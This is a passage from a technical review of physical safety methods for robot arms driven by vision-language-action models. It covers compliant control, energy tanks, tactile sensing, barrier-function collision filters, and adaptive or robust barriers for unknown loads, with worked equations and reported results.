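- A controller carries them out at 1,000 Hz. When the measured force exceeds a threshold, it multiplies the stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, without waiting for either model.

With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a robot whose target position is 50 mm inside a cupboard wall pushes on the wall with 50 newtons. At the lowest factor, which reduces the stiffness to 200 N/m, the same error produces 10 newtons.

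Zhang and colleagues tested the system in simulation with three VLAs, π0, RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT, on eight tasks that included inserting a peg, plugging in a charger, opening drawers and pushing a plate. A run failed if the contact force exceeded 30 newtons three times in a row. Average success rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, and the highest success rate on any task rose from 54% to 76%. They report that the remaining failures came mostly from misalignment and slipping rather than excessive force.

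The low starting point matters as much as the gain. With ordinary scoring, π0 completed 91% of runs in Lee and colleagues' LIBERO tests. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that many runs counted as successes involve forces above 30 newtons.

The experiment doesn't show how much the vision-language model contributed. The adaptor replaced each VLA's usual controller, but it wasn't compared with a soft controller of fixed stiffness, which might have achieved much of the same gain. The system also softens only the arm, so it can't stop the gripper's fingers from crushing what they hold.

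On a real arm, a version with π0.5 pushed a 3 kg box at a stiffness of 800–1,000 N/m and wiped a whiteboard at 400–600 N/m. The forces stayed within the limit in both, but the paper gives no success rates for either task.

### Limiting energy

Another approach limits the energy that a robot can put into a contact. A controlled robot is passive if its stored energy never rises by more than the energy its surroundings supply:

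*V*(*t*) − *V*(0) ≤ ∫ *F* · *v* d*t*,

where *V* is the energy stored in the robot and its controller, *F* the outside force and *v* the velocity at the point of contact. A passive robot can therefore give out only the energy it started with plus whatever it has received.

An energy tank limits the work a robot's motors can do under any policy. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) describes the tank as a store of virtual energy in the control software. The software subtracts the motors' work from an initial budget and disconnects the policy's commands when the budget runs out. With a budget of 2 joules, an arm that pushes a box with 20 newtons stops driving it after 10 cm.

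Passivity alone doesn't make a robot safe. An arm that presses on a rigid table without moving does no work, so the energy tank doesn't limit that force. Califano and colleagues warn that the arm can also use the tank's energy too quickly. If all 2 joules go into accelerating an effective mass of 6 kg, it reaches about 0.8 m/s. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) therefore adds a limit on power. If the limit is 5 watts and a policy commands 50 newtons at 0.4 m/s, or 20 watts, the controller scales the command down to a quarter.

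The size of the energy budget also matters, because a tank with far more energy than the task needs still satisfies the definition but never runs out in time to prevent harm. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (Zanella, Palli and colleagues, 2023) proposes using simulation to learn a policy and estimate how much energy its task requires. An unexpectedly empty tank would then indicate that something had gone wrong.

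Hidden mass complicates that estimate. Lifting 0.5 kg by 40 cm takes about 2 joules, while lifting 2 kg takes about 8. If the budget for the lift is 2.5 joules, the heavier object rises only about 13 cm before the tank is empty. The early stop would reveal the extra weight, but the robot must then hold or lower the object, because cutting the commands could let it fall.

### Inserting a connector

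*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) combines an energy tank with a VLA and tests the combination on inserting connectors. The VLA proposes which object to use, which stage the task has reached, and values for the mass, damping and stiffness in the spring-damper law, but it doesn't command the motors.

A separate program checks these proposals 250 times a second. It keeps each value within a fixed range, adds damping when the apparent mass rises quickly, and draws energy from the tank for any increase in stiffness. For example, raising the stiffness by 1,000 N/m while the arm is 20 mm from its target adds ½ × 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.2 joules to the virtual spring. If the tank holds too little energy, the program makes only part of the change. A force monitor also slows the arm when the sideways force reaches 15 newtons and stops it at 25.

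| Test | PaCo-VLA | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme proposals that broke the passivity condition (1,000 per version) | 0% | 50.5% without the check |
| Connector insertion, simulated (192 trials each) | 31.8% success | 26.0% with an energy tank and no VLA |
| Connector insertion, real (30 trials each) | 27 successes | 18 with an energy tank, 11 with the same check but no VLA |
| Plugging in a car charger, real (30 trials each) | 17 successes | 4 with π0.5 |

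In the simulated insertions, PaCo-VLA never broke the passivity condition, which limits energy, yet 4.7% of trials exceeded the force or torque limits. This confirms that a limit on energy can't replace a limit on force. In the real insertions, all three controllers stayed within the force limits, so PaCo-VLA's advantage there was in completing the task rather than in safety.

In another simulated test, Cao and colleagues added such a safety check to π0.5, an ordinary VLA. The share of trials that stayed within the limits rose from 87.5% to 95.8%, while the success rate remained at 26.4%.

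These experiments involve uncertain contact but not an uncertain load. The gripper stayed closed on a connector fixture throughout the real-world insertions, so the robot never had to judge the connector's weight or keep it from slipping.

### What force and touch sensors measure

A force sensor in the wrist can weigh an object and locate its centre of mass. For example, if a 10-newton object produces a torque of 0.2 newton-metres, its centre of mass must be 2 cm off centre. But the sensor can't measure how hard two fingers squeeze, because their forces point in opposite directions and cancel out at the wrist. Measuring the squeeze requires sensors in the fingers or an estimate from the gripper's motor.

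Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026), in *SAFE*, fitted one gripper finger with two thin films that pick up vibrations. The sensing hardware costs about $84. A classifier uses the vibrations and readings from the gripper's motor to recognise slipping and cracking. The robot starts with a light grip and tries a small lift. If the object slips, the robot returns to its starting height, closes again with 1.2 times the motor current and tries the lift again.

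The researchers compared this method with a fixed gentle grip and a fixed firm one:

| Object | Trials per method | Gentle grip | Firm grip | Adaptive grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggshell | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Water bottle, 9.6 g | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Water bottle, 277 g | 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Water bottle, 547 g | 4 | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| All objects tested | 46 | 71.7% | 60.9% | 91.3% |

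The gentle grip failed on the heaviest bottle, and the firm grip broke every eggshell. The adaptive grip needed no advance information about the object, but it failed once with each of the two heavier bottles.

Detecting a crack can limit further damage but doesn't prevent the crack. The classifier also mistook 5.7% of normal half-second recordings for cracks, and a false alarm can make the robot abandon a good grasp. The robot was also tested on a soap-coated glass beaker that was not in the training data. It succeeded in all 7 trials at about 51 g but in only 7 of 11 at about 167 g. One of the successful grasps took 13 test lifts.

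The robot in *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* measures both ends of the safe range of grip force. With the object in the air, it slowly loosens its grip until the object starts to slip, then tightens at once. It later squeezes harder and stops if the measured force no longer rises as expected, a sign that the object is giving way. For a piece of tofu, this produced a range of 0.5 to 1.3 newtons. The initial maximum was 2 newtons, which destroyed the tofu in trials without the squeeze test. The squeeze test can find the limit for tofu because tofu yields gradually, but a wine glass may crack without that warning.

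Touch also can't replace a camera. In *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026), a real robot hand that used touch without vision failed in 73 of 100 attempts. The object slipped during the lift in 35 of those failures, and the hand closed on nothing in 15.

### Adding touch to a policy

A VLA doesn't automatically benefit from a new sensor. *AT-VLA* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) added fingertip force readings to a VLA that had learned without them. It tested several versions on a real robot, giving each version 15 attempts at each of four tasks: unzipping a bag, using a stamp, wiping a vase and unscrewing a lid.

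| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| No touch | 22% |
| Touch readings always in use | 13% |
| Touch readings in use only during contact | 39% |
| The same, with touch processed faster than images | 50% |

Simply adding the touch readings made the policy worse. Most of the extra failures happened while the robot was trying to grasp the object, and the network's attention had shifted from the object to the area around it. Li and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar input disrupted what the VLA had learned from images, so they trained a small network to turn on the touch readings only when it detects contact. In the best version, the policy can respond to a new reading within 0.04 seconds.

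Other experiments also found that success depends on how the network receives force readings. In *ForceVLA2* (2026), average success was 5% when force readings went through the vision-language model and 66% when the network combined them with the robot's state. In *VisForce* (2026), drawing the measured force onto the camera image instead of supplying it as numbers raised success on one task from 4 of 20 trials to 13 of 20.

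Touch sensing may improve even a well-designed policy only a little. Adding it raised the average success of *T-WLA* (2026) from 44.25% to 51.0% on moving an egg, picking up a thin sheet, stacking paper cups and dragging a loaded bag. The largest gains, 9 percentage points each, were on the sheet and the bag. ForceVLA's very low scores in *PhyDEX*, despite its wrist sensor, are consistent with this.

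Success rates can understate how much force sensing improves safety. In *Towards Exploratory and Focused Manipulation with Bimanual Active Perception* (2026), force sensing raised success on two tasks by 16.7 and 13.3 percentage points. It also lowered the average peak vertical force by 29% and 22% of that force's usual range.

Most of these policies still can't command a force. *Wrench-ACT* (2026) points out that they take force as an input but output a motion, so the contact force depends on how the controller and the object respond. A policy might correctly detect that a jar is heavy but still have no direct way to command a firmer grip.

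### Heavy loads, fragile objects and spills

A soft controller can cause an accident when the load is heavier than expected, because the arm sags. In the pouring trials by Jaszczuk and colleagues, the arm hit the table every time it used the soft controller. A sagging arm can also snag a held object on the edge of a shelf and pull it out of the fingers.

Reducing stiffness in response to force could make this worse. A 3.5 kg object weighs about 34 newtons. If a controller with a 30-newton threshold treats that weight as contact, it softens the arm just as the arm takes the load. The arm's sag then increases from 34 mm at 1,000 N/m to 172 mm at 200 N/m. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this case, since their robot pushed the heavy box instead of lifting it.

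The most successful controller in the pouring trials compensated for the load, which removes much of the sag and so lets the arm stay soft. At a stiffness of 400 N/m, an error of 0.5 kg in the measured weight shifts the gripper by only 12 mm. But if a 2 kg object slips out, the controller keeps applying the compensating force until it detects the loss, and the arm moves toward a point 49 mm above its target.

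A force limit also has to suit the object. A limit of 30 newtons would not have protected the simulated light bulb in *RUMI*, which broke at 10 newtons, or the more fragile tofu. But a robot limited to 10 newtons for every object can't lift anything heavier than about 1 kg.

Spills can happen at forces well below any of these limits. Holding a 0.4 kg mug of coffee takes about 4 newtons, and tipping it over someone's lap takes hardly any more. To prevent a spill, a controller has to limit the mug's tilt and acceleration as well as the force.

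## How does a safety filter keep a learned policy's actions within limits?

A safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes and changes any that would break a limit. It can keep the arm from touching something at all, whereas compliant control limits the force once the arm makes contact. In simulated tests, such filters have cut VLAs' collisions by more than half without retraining the models. However, they protect the things around the robot and place almost no limits on how it handles the object it picks up.

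### The barrier condition

Most of these filters use a control barrier function (CBF), a function *h* of the robot's state that is non-negative when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For a hand near an obstacle, *h* can be the distance between them minus the required clearance. The states with *h* ≥ 0 form the safe set, and the filter has to keep the robot's state inside it.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: a system stays in the safe set if and only if *h* never falls at the boundary, where *h* = 0. A controller that applied this rule only at the boundary would let the arm approach at full speed and then demand an instant stop. If it applied the rule everywhere, the hand could never move closer to the obstacle. The CBF condition lies between these extremes:

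d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary not at all.

To see why this keeps the robot safe, multiply *h* by e^(*αt*) and differentiate:

d/d*t* (*h* e^(*αt*)) = e^(*αt*) (d*h*/d*t* + *αh*) ≥ 0.

The product never decreases, so *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0) e^(−*αt*). The right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. If an error pushes the robot out, *h* becomes negative and the condition requires *h* to rise, which brings the robot back.

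Suppose the required clearance is 5 cm and a hand is 15 cm from an obstacle, so *h* = 0.10 m. If *α* is 2 per second, the hand may approach at no more than 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 m/s. If the policy outputs 0.5 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.2 m/s. Once *h* has fallen to 0.05 m, the limit is 0.1 m/s.

A larger *α* makes the filter intervene later and more sharply. If *α* is 10 per second, the hand can keep moving at 0.5 m/s until *h* is 5 cm, but it then has to slow down at 5 m/s². If the hand is carrying an open mug, this deceleration tilts the liquid's surface by about 27 degrees, so the filter could cause a spill while preventing a collision.

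### The nearest permitted action

Many actions usually satisfy the condition. The filter chooses among them with a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that minimises a squared distance under linear limits:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*ₚ‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where *u*ₚ is the policy's action and *u* the one the robot carries out. If the action is the hand's velocity, d*h*/d*t* = *n* · *u*, where *n* is a vector of length 1 that points from the obstacle to the hand. With one obstacle and no other limits, the solution is

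*u* = *u*ₚ + max(0, −*αh* − *n* · *u*ₚ) *n*.

Suppose the policy in the example commands 0.5 m/s toward the obstacle and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter adds 0.3 m/s away from the obstacle. That leaves 0.2 m/s toward it and the full 0.3 m/s sideways, so the hand may slide past. If the policy commands only motion straight toward the obstacle, the hand slows as it nears the clearance limit and gets stuck there, because the program computes one action at a time and doesn't plan a way around.

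### AEGIS

A barrier function requires positions and shapes, but a VLA receives images and words. The filter also needs to distinguish obstacles from the target, because otherwise it would stop the gripper from grasping anything. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS that gets this information from the cameras and the instruction:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton".
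2. GroundingDINO, a detector that locates objects from a text description, draws a box around it.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the pixels in the box into points in space. To remove errors, the system discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
4. The system fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses those points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, surrounds the gripper.
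5. The barrier function is the shortest distance between the two ellipsoids. Twenty times a second, the quadratic program adjusts the VLA's action if necessary, which takes about 0.4 milliseconds.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, either near the target or in the robot's path. Each method made 1,600 runs, and a collision didn't end a run. Each pair of numbers gives the result for π0.5 alone and with AEGIS:

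| Task group | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial (layout varies) | 14.0%, 68.0% | 59.3%, 68.5% |
| Goal (instruction varies) | 20.0%, 76.5% | 60.0%, 82.8% |
| Object (target varies) | 18.0%, 71.3% | 57.5%, 72.5% |
| Long (several steps) | 16.5%, 59.8% | 54.3%, 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1%, 68.9% | 57.8%, 67.5% |

The filter raised the average success rate because collisions often ruin the task, for example when a fallen obstacle hides the target. But the success rate on the long tasks fell by 8 percentage points.

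Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects. Yet 31% of runs included a collision, which they attribute to wrong obstacle names, wrong locations and ellipsoids that were too small. Step 3 could make an ellipsoid too small, since discarding the outermost points can leave a bottle's neck or a mug's handle outside it. AEGIS also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things. Hu and colleagues also tested AEGIS on a real arm but report no success rates for those trials.

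### Moving hazards

AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, at the start of a task, so its ellipsoid is in the wrong place if the obstacle moves. Querying a large vision-language model at every step would be too slow. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the necessary information from the VLA itself. A VLA contains many attention heads, which determine how much weight the network gives to each part of its input. In π0.5, one head consistently concentrates weight on the object the arm is about to approach.

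The KNOWS filter treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object stands out clearly, it treats them all as obstacles. A separate vision network updates each object's position at every step. Reading the attention takes under a millisecond, and the whole filter takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 commands per second.

They compared KNOWS with a filter like AEGIS that received one obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. These are averages over the four task groups:

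| Filter | Still obstacles: collisions | Still obstacles: safe success | Moving obstacles: collisions | Moving obstacles: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle located once | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

Safe success means the robot completed the task without a collision. The older approach lost nearly all its benefit when obstacles moved, while KNOWS did about equally well whether or not they moved.

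Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, kept AEGIS's method of finding the obstacle and added a tracker that uses the movement of pixels between images to follow it. The filter also protects more of the arm, using five ellipsoids to cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. Across six simulated conditions, five with a moving hazard and one with a stationary hazard, the filter reduced π0.5's collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised its safe success rate from 29.4% to 50.4%. AEGIS had collisions in 35.7% of the same runs.

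These rates count any disturbance that moves the hazard by more than about 1 mm. In the tests with still obstacles, collisions without the filter moved the hazard by a median of 148 mm, compared with 33 mm for the collisions that remained when the filter covered the wrist and forearm.

Perfect perception would remove only some of the remaining collisions. In the condition where the hazard moved away by 300 mm, the collision rate was 22.4% with the tracker and 18.4% when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and motion. In tests with a real SO-101 arm and a person moving the hazard by hand, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

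### The whole arm and the object it holds

A long object in the gripper can hit things that the gripper itself would miss. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protect the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their filter doesn't name obstacles. It divides the space around the robot into small cells, marks which ones are occupied, and computes *h* everywhere by solving Poisson's equation,

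∂²*h*/∂*x*² + ∂²*h*/∂*y*² + ∂²*h*/∂*z*² = *f*,

where *f* is negative and *h* is zero on every obstacle's surface. The solution is positive throughout the free space and varies smoothly, so a single function covers obstacles of any shape.

The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points spread over the arm, and enlarges the obstacles slightly to cover the gaps between points. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points around it. Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter on SafeLIBERO and re-ran AEGIS with the correct obstacle names supplied:

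| Filter | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held object ignored | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Including the held object removed more than half of the remaining collisions. The full filter had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but about the same rate of safe success, because it left more tasks unfinished. Some failures occurred when the policy was pushed off its path and tried to pick up an object that the filter kept it from touching. For a home robot, the lower collision rate could justify leaving more tasks unfinished, since stopping short of a glass usually does less harm than knocking it over.

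On a real arm, the filter kept the robot and the banana it was carrying clear of a person and a ball that repeatedly entered the arm's workspace. The demonstration included two completed pick-and-place tasks and did not measure how often the filter works. It required two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, far more sensing than most VLAs use.

### How corrections disrupt a policy

A filter can prevent a collision and still make the task fail. Most policies learn from demonstrations in which nothing pushes the arm aside, so a correction can move the arm to a position outside the training data. Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS lift the gripper higher than in almost any demonstration, after which the policy sometimes behaved erratically and never returned to the task.

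*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by slowing the arm down without changing its path. The filter turns each action chunk into a smooth trajectory, then repeatedly checks whether the robot could still stop along that path before reaching any place a nearby person might move into. If it couldn't, the filter brakes. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs.

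In a real sorting task beside a person, a policy with this filter succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 43% with a CBF filter and 77% with no filter. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 69% of runs on average with this filter and 4% with the CBF filter. Braking works well when the obstacle is a hand that will soon move away, but the robot will wait indefinitely if someone has left a vase in its path.

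*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case by adding a route. When the VLA's next action chunk would run into an obstacle, the method compares a path to the left with one to the right. It then changes what the quadratic program minimises so that the solution leans toward the next point on the better path, while keeping the barrier condition in force. Safe success on SafeLIBERO rose only from 47.2% with AEGIS to 49.7%, a difference of eight runs in 320, which could be chance.

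### Demonstrations that prepare a policy for the filter

Another remedy is to change the training data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this on a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. Each policy trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more of one of three kinds:

- **Direct:** the operator takes the usual path, and nothing blocks it.
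- **Varied:** the operator takes curved or offset paths, with no obstacle.
- **Avoidance:** the operator goes around an obstacle on the left, on the right or over the top.

The filter followed the design of AEGIS. With it, no policy had a collision. The table shows safe success over 20 runs for each result:

| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T N1.5 |
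|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct, with filter | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

For π0.5, adding the filter to a policy trained on direct paths turned almost every collision into a task failure. Training on the varied demonstrations prevented most of these failures, although the demonstrations included no obstacles to avoid.

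The benefit came from the variety of the demonstrations rather than their number. With the number held fixed, success at the sponge task rose as the demonstrations showed more ways around the obstacle, from one to three. Obstacle avoidance also transferred between tasks. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations for the sponge task and 100 direct demonstrations for the drawer task, a policy closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% after training on direct demonstrations alone.

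Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Let *D*₀ be the distance between the states in the ordinary data and those the robot meets under the filter, and *D*₁ the same distance for the added data. If the added data makes up a fraction *β* of the total, the distance for the mixture is at most

(1 − *β*)*D*₀ + *βD*₁.

The mixture is therefore closer than the ordinary data whenever *D*₁ is smaller than *D*₀. The proof doesn't show which demonstrations meet that condition, because nobody knows in advance which states the filter will cause. The experiments are better evidence that demonstrations with varied paths meet it.

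Training on varied paths did not remove the need for the filter. Without the filter, the π0.5 policy trained this way avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles but only 50% with unfamiliar ones. The policy trained on avoidance did worse, at 65% and 35%.

Developers can also train a policy with the filter switched on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains policies by trial and error while the filter corrects their actions, so they learn strategies that rarely trigger it. This method suits training in simulation better than learning from recorded demonstrations, because no filter was active when the demonstrations were recorded.

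### Training safety into the policy

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, use no filter during operation and try to make the policy itself safe. They trained a simulated mobile robot by reinforcement learning with two scores, a reward *R* for completing the task and a cost *C* for unsafe acts. Training maximises

*R* − *λC*

and raises the weight *λ* as long as the average cost exceeds a set limit. The robot practised in scenes with deliberate hazards, such as tight corners, crowded fragile items, a knife at the edge of a counter and a hot stove.

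Zhang and colleagues compared the result with FLaRe, a similar method that rewards only task completion. Each pair gives FLaRe's result and then SafeVLA's:

| Task | Tasks completed | Average safety cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 86.5% | 12.4, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 92.8% | 7.1, 0.4 |
| Find and pick up an object | 60.5%, 63.7% | 43.4, 8.1 |

The total cost fell by 84% without reducing the success rate. The policy also stayed fairly safe on tasks designed to be impossible, where its average cost was 2.2. FLaRe's was 71.7 because it kept colliding with things.

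But this method limits the average cost over many runs, whereas a CBF filter checks every action. With an average cost of 8.1, a typical fetching task still involves several violations. The costs also came from a simulator that registers every violation, and a policy can't learn to avoid a hazard the simulator leaves out.

Training can cover hazards that are hard to express as a distance, such as disturbing a pile of dishes so that one slides off later. A filter can apply a new limit, such as a larger clearance around a child, without retraining the policy. A developer could use both, since they act at different stages.

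### What the filters assume

The proof of the barrier condition is sound, so a collision means that one of its assumptions failed. The most obvious assumption is that perception is correct. Agarwal tested this by shifting the ellipsoid away from a stationary hazard. The filter kept 92% of its benefit with a 25 mm error and 73% with a 50 mm error. Naming errors are rarer but more serious. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object.

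The arm must also carry out the filtered command accurately. If the filter limits speed to 0.2 m/s but the arm is still moving at 0.3 m/s, the condition no longer holds. An unexpectedly heavy object makes such errors more likely. The SafeLIBERO results provide little evidence about this because LIBERO's objects are so light.

VLPSA's protection of a held object also depends on the object not moving in the gripper. Wilkinson and colleagues add a margin for small shifts, but a developer has to choose its size in advance, and a lopsided bottle that swings down between the fingers could move farther than the margin allows. Wilkinson and colleagues list large slips as one cause of the remaining collisions.

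Sometimes no available action satisfies the condition, for instance when a person's hand approaches faster than the arm can retreat. KNOWS then makes an emergency stop, which can shake a heavy object out of a weak grip. Agarwal's filter instead carries out the policy's original action, so it offers no protection in these cases.

Finally, a formula must be able to express the hazard in terms of positions and shapes. It can do this for "stay 5 cm from the vase", but for "don't spill the soup" only if the system knows how full the bowl is. "Don't crush the egg" concerns force, which none of these collision filters measures.

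The filter has to make an exception for the target object, because the gripper must touch it. AEGIS protects one named obstacle, KNOWS removes the target from its list of obstacles, and VLPSA clears the target from its map. A robot could therefore satisfy every barrier condition while crushing a glass or lifting a jar too heavy for its grip.

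## Does the filter's guarantee survive an unknown load or surface?

A safety filter's guarantee holds for an unknown load or surface only if its calculation allows for the true value. Engineers can ensure this when the value lies within a known range, but the robot must then move more slowly or keep a greater distance. Most tests so far have used simulations or drones rather than real arms. For hazards without a simple formula, such as spilling, researchers have trained networks to act as barriers. One prevented every spill in a test with a real arm, but nobody can prove it would do so with other objects.

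### How a hidden load breaks the guarantee

Filters such as AEGIS and VLPSA assume that the arm follows their velocity commands. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute some of VLPSA's remaining collisions in simulation to the arm no longer following its commands after a contact.

An arm with limited braking force also needs room to stop, so its barrier function has to include the stopping distance:

*h* = *D* − *Mv*²/(2*B*),

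where *D* is the distance to the limit and, as before, *M* is the moving mass, *v* its speed and *B* the braking force. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg that moves horizontally at 1 m/s and brakes with 20 newtons stops in 0.10 m. With a hidden 2 kg load, it needs 0.15 m. If the barrier reserves only 0.10 m, the arm crosses the limit at 0.58 m/s and stops 5 cm beyond it.

The barrier condition shows why. If the filter uses a mass *M*₀ and the true mass is *M*, full braking changes *h* at the rate

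d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 − *M*₀/*M*).

When the two masses are equal, this is zero, so full braking can always keep the arm in the safe set. With *M*₀ = 4 kg and *M* = 6 kg, *h* falls at 0.33 m/s when the arm is moving at 1 m/s, even under full braking. At the boundary, no available action satisfies the condition. The filter's calculation uses 4 kg, so it still finds a solution and gives no warning. If *M*₀ is too high, the arm only stops earlier than necessary.

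An unknown surface causes the same kind of error. A box that a robot has pushed to 1 m/s slides another *v*²/(2*μ*g) after contact ends, whatever the box weighs. That distance is 0.10 m if the friction coefficient *μ* between the box and the floor is 0.5, and 0.25 m if *μ* is 0.2. A wheeled robot that brakes with locked wheels from the same speed needs the same distances to stop.

### Allowing for the worst load

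A robust barrier enforces the condition for every load in a known range. The heaviest load needs the most distance to stop, so *M* becomes the largest possible total mass. If the load can be anything up to 6 kg, the arm in the example has to reserve 0.25 m for stopping from 1 m/s. With only 0.10 m available, it has to slow to 0.63 m/s, even when the gripper is empty. The guarantee then depends on the load being at most 6 kg and the brakes delivering 20 newtons.

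The heaviest load isn't always the worst. For example, a light box speeds up more than a heavy one under the same push. Knoedler, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both ends of the range in *Sim2CBF*. Their filter uses a physics simulator instead of a formula to keep an arm from toppling a box. For each candidate action, the simulator takes one step and then runs a backup policy that pulls the arm back. The barrier value depends on the worst tilt in any of these simulated futures.

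A simulated seven-joint arm handled a box whose mass could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7 kg. The filter simulated both extremes, and 92% of 50 trials were safe. The four failures are consistent with the proof, which covers only the moments that the simulator checks and assumes no disturbances. Checking only the extremes also assumes that no mass in between is worse.

The heaviest box also weighed only 1.3 times as much as the lightest, while Xu's full milk carton weighed nearly ten times as much as the original. On a real arm, the filter corrected a remote operator who was trying to topple a cereal box, but the researchers had given it the box's weight and dimensions.

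Two tests on real robots involved small errors in the assumed mass. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026), an arm carried 7.5 kg while its learned safety function was based on 6.8 kg. It was safe in 80% of trials, compared with 30% and 40% for two other methods. The paper reports that the mismatch did no harm, which is plausible for an error of about 10%. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes trials on a 102 kg humanoid whose model used a mass of 96 kg. Both errors are much smaller than the difference in mass between an empty container and a full one.

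### Adapting to the load

An adaptive barrier updates an estimate of the unknown quantity while the robot moves. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, showed how to do this without ever needing the estimate to be accurate. Suppose the barrier value changes at the rate

d*h*/d*t* = *p* + *qθ*,

where *θ* is an unknown constant, *q* measures how strongly it affects *h*, and *p* is everything the robot can calculate, including the effect of its own action. The robot keeps an estimate *θ̂*. The proof uses a stricter quantity that subtracts a penalty for the estimation error:

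*H* = *h* − (*θ* − *θ̂*)²/(2*γ*).

If the robot changes its estimate at the rate −*γq*, the unknown *θ* cancels out, and d*H*/d*t* = *p* + *qθ̂*. The filter can calculate this, so it permits only actions that make it zero or more. *H* then never falls, and since *h* is at least as large as *H*, the robot stays safe as long as *H* was not negative at the start. That requires

*γ* ≥ *c*²/(2*h*₀),

where *c* is the largest possible initial error and *h*₀ the initial barrier value. A robot that starts closer to the limit has to adapt faster.

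Suppose a hand starts 10 cm from its limit and drifts toward it at an unknown speed of up to 0.1 m/s. With the smallest permitted *γ*, 0.05 m/s², an estimate that starts at zero takes 2 seconds to reach a true drift of 0.1 m/s. If the hand only cancels the estimated drift, it moves 10 cm in that time and stops at the limit.

The drawback is caution. According to its own estimate, the robot may never move closer to the limit. Taylor and Ames showed that simply substituting the usual condition, which allows a gradual approach, can let the robot leave the safe set. Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, allow a gradual approach by adding a reserve. If d*ĥ*/d*t* is the rate calculated with the current estimate, their condition is

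d*ĥ*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h* − *c*²/(2*γ*)),

where *c* is now the largest error still possible. With *c* = 0.1 m/s and *γ* = 0.2 m/s², the hand stops 2.5 cm short of its limit.

The robot can shrink this reserve by discarding every value of *θ* that is inconsistent with its measurements, given a known limit on their noise. Halving the largest possible error cuts the reserve to a quarter. In a simulated aircraft manoeuvre, Lopez and colleagues narrowed the ranges of two unknown quantities by 63.0% and 90.5%, which let the aircraft use 97.9% of its permitted pitch rate. In a second manoeuvre, one range narrowed by only 16.5% because the motion provided little information about that quantity.

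Narrowing the range of possible masses also reduces the stopping distance the arm has to reserve. If the arm pushes with 12 newtons and accelerates at 1.85 to 2.18 m/s², allowing for measurement error, its total mass is between 5.5 and 6.5 kg. It can then reserve 0.16 m instead of 0.25 m.

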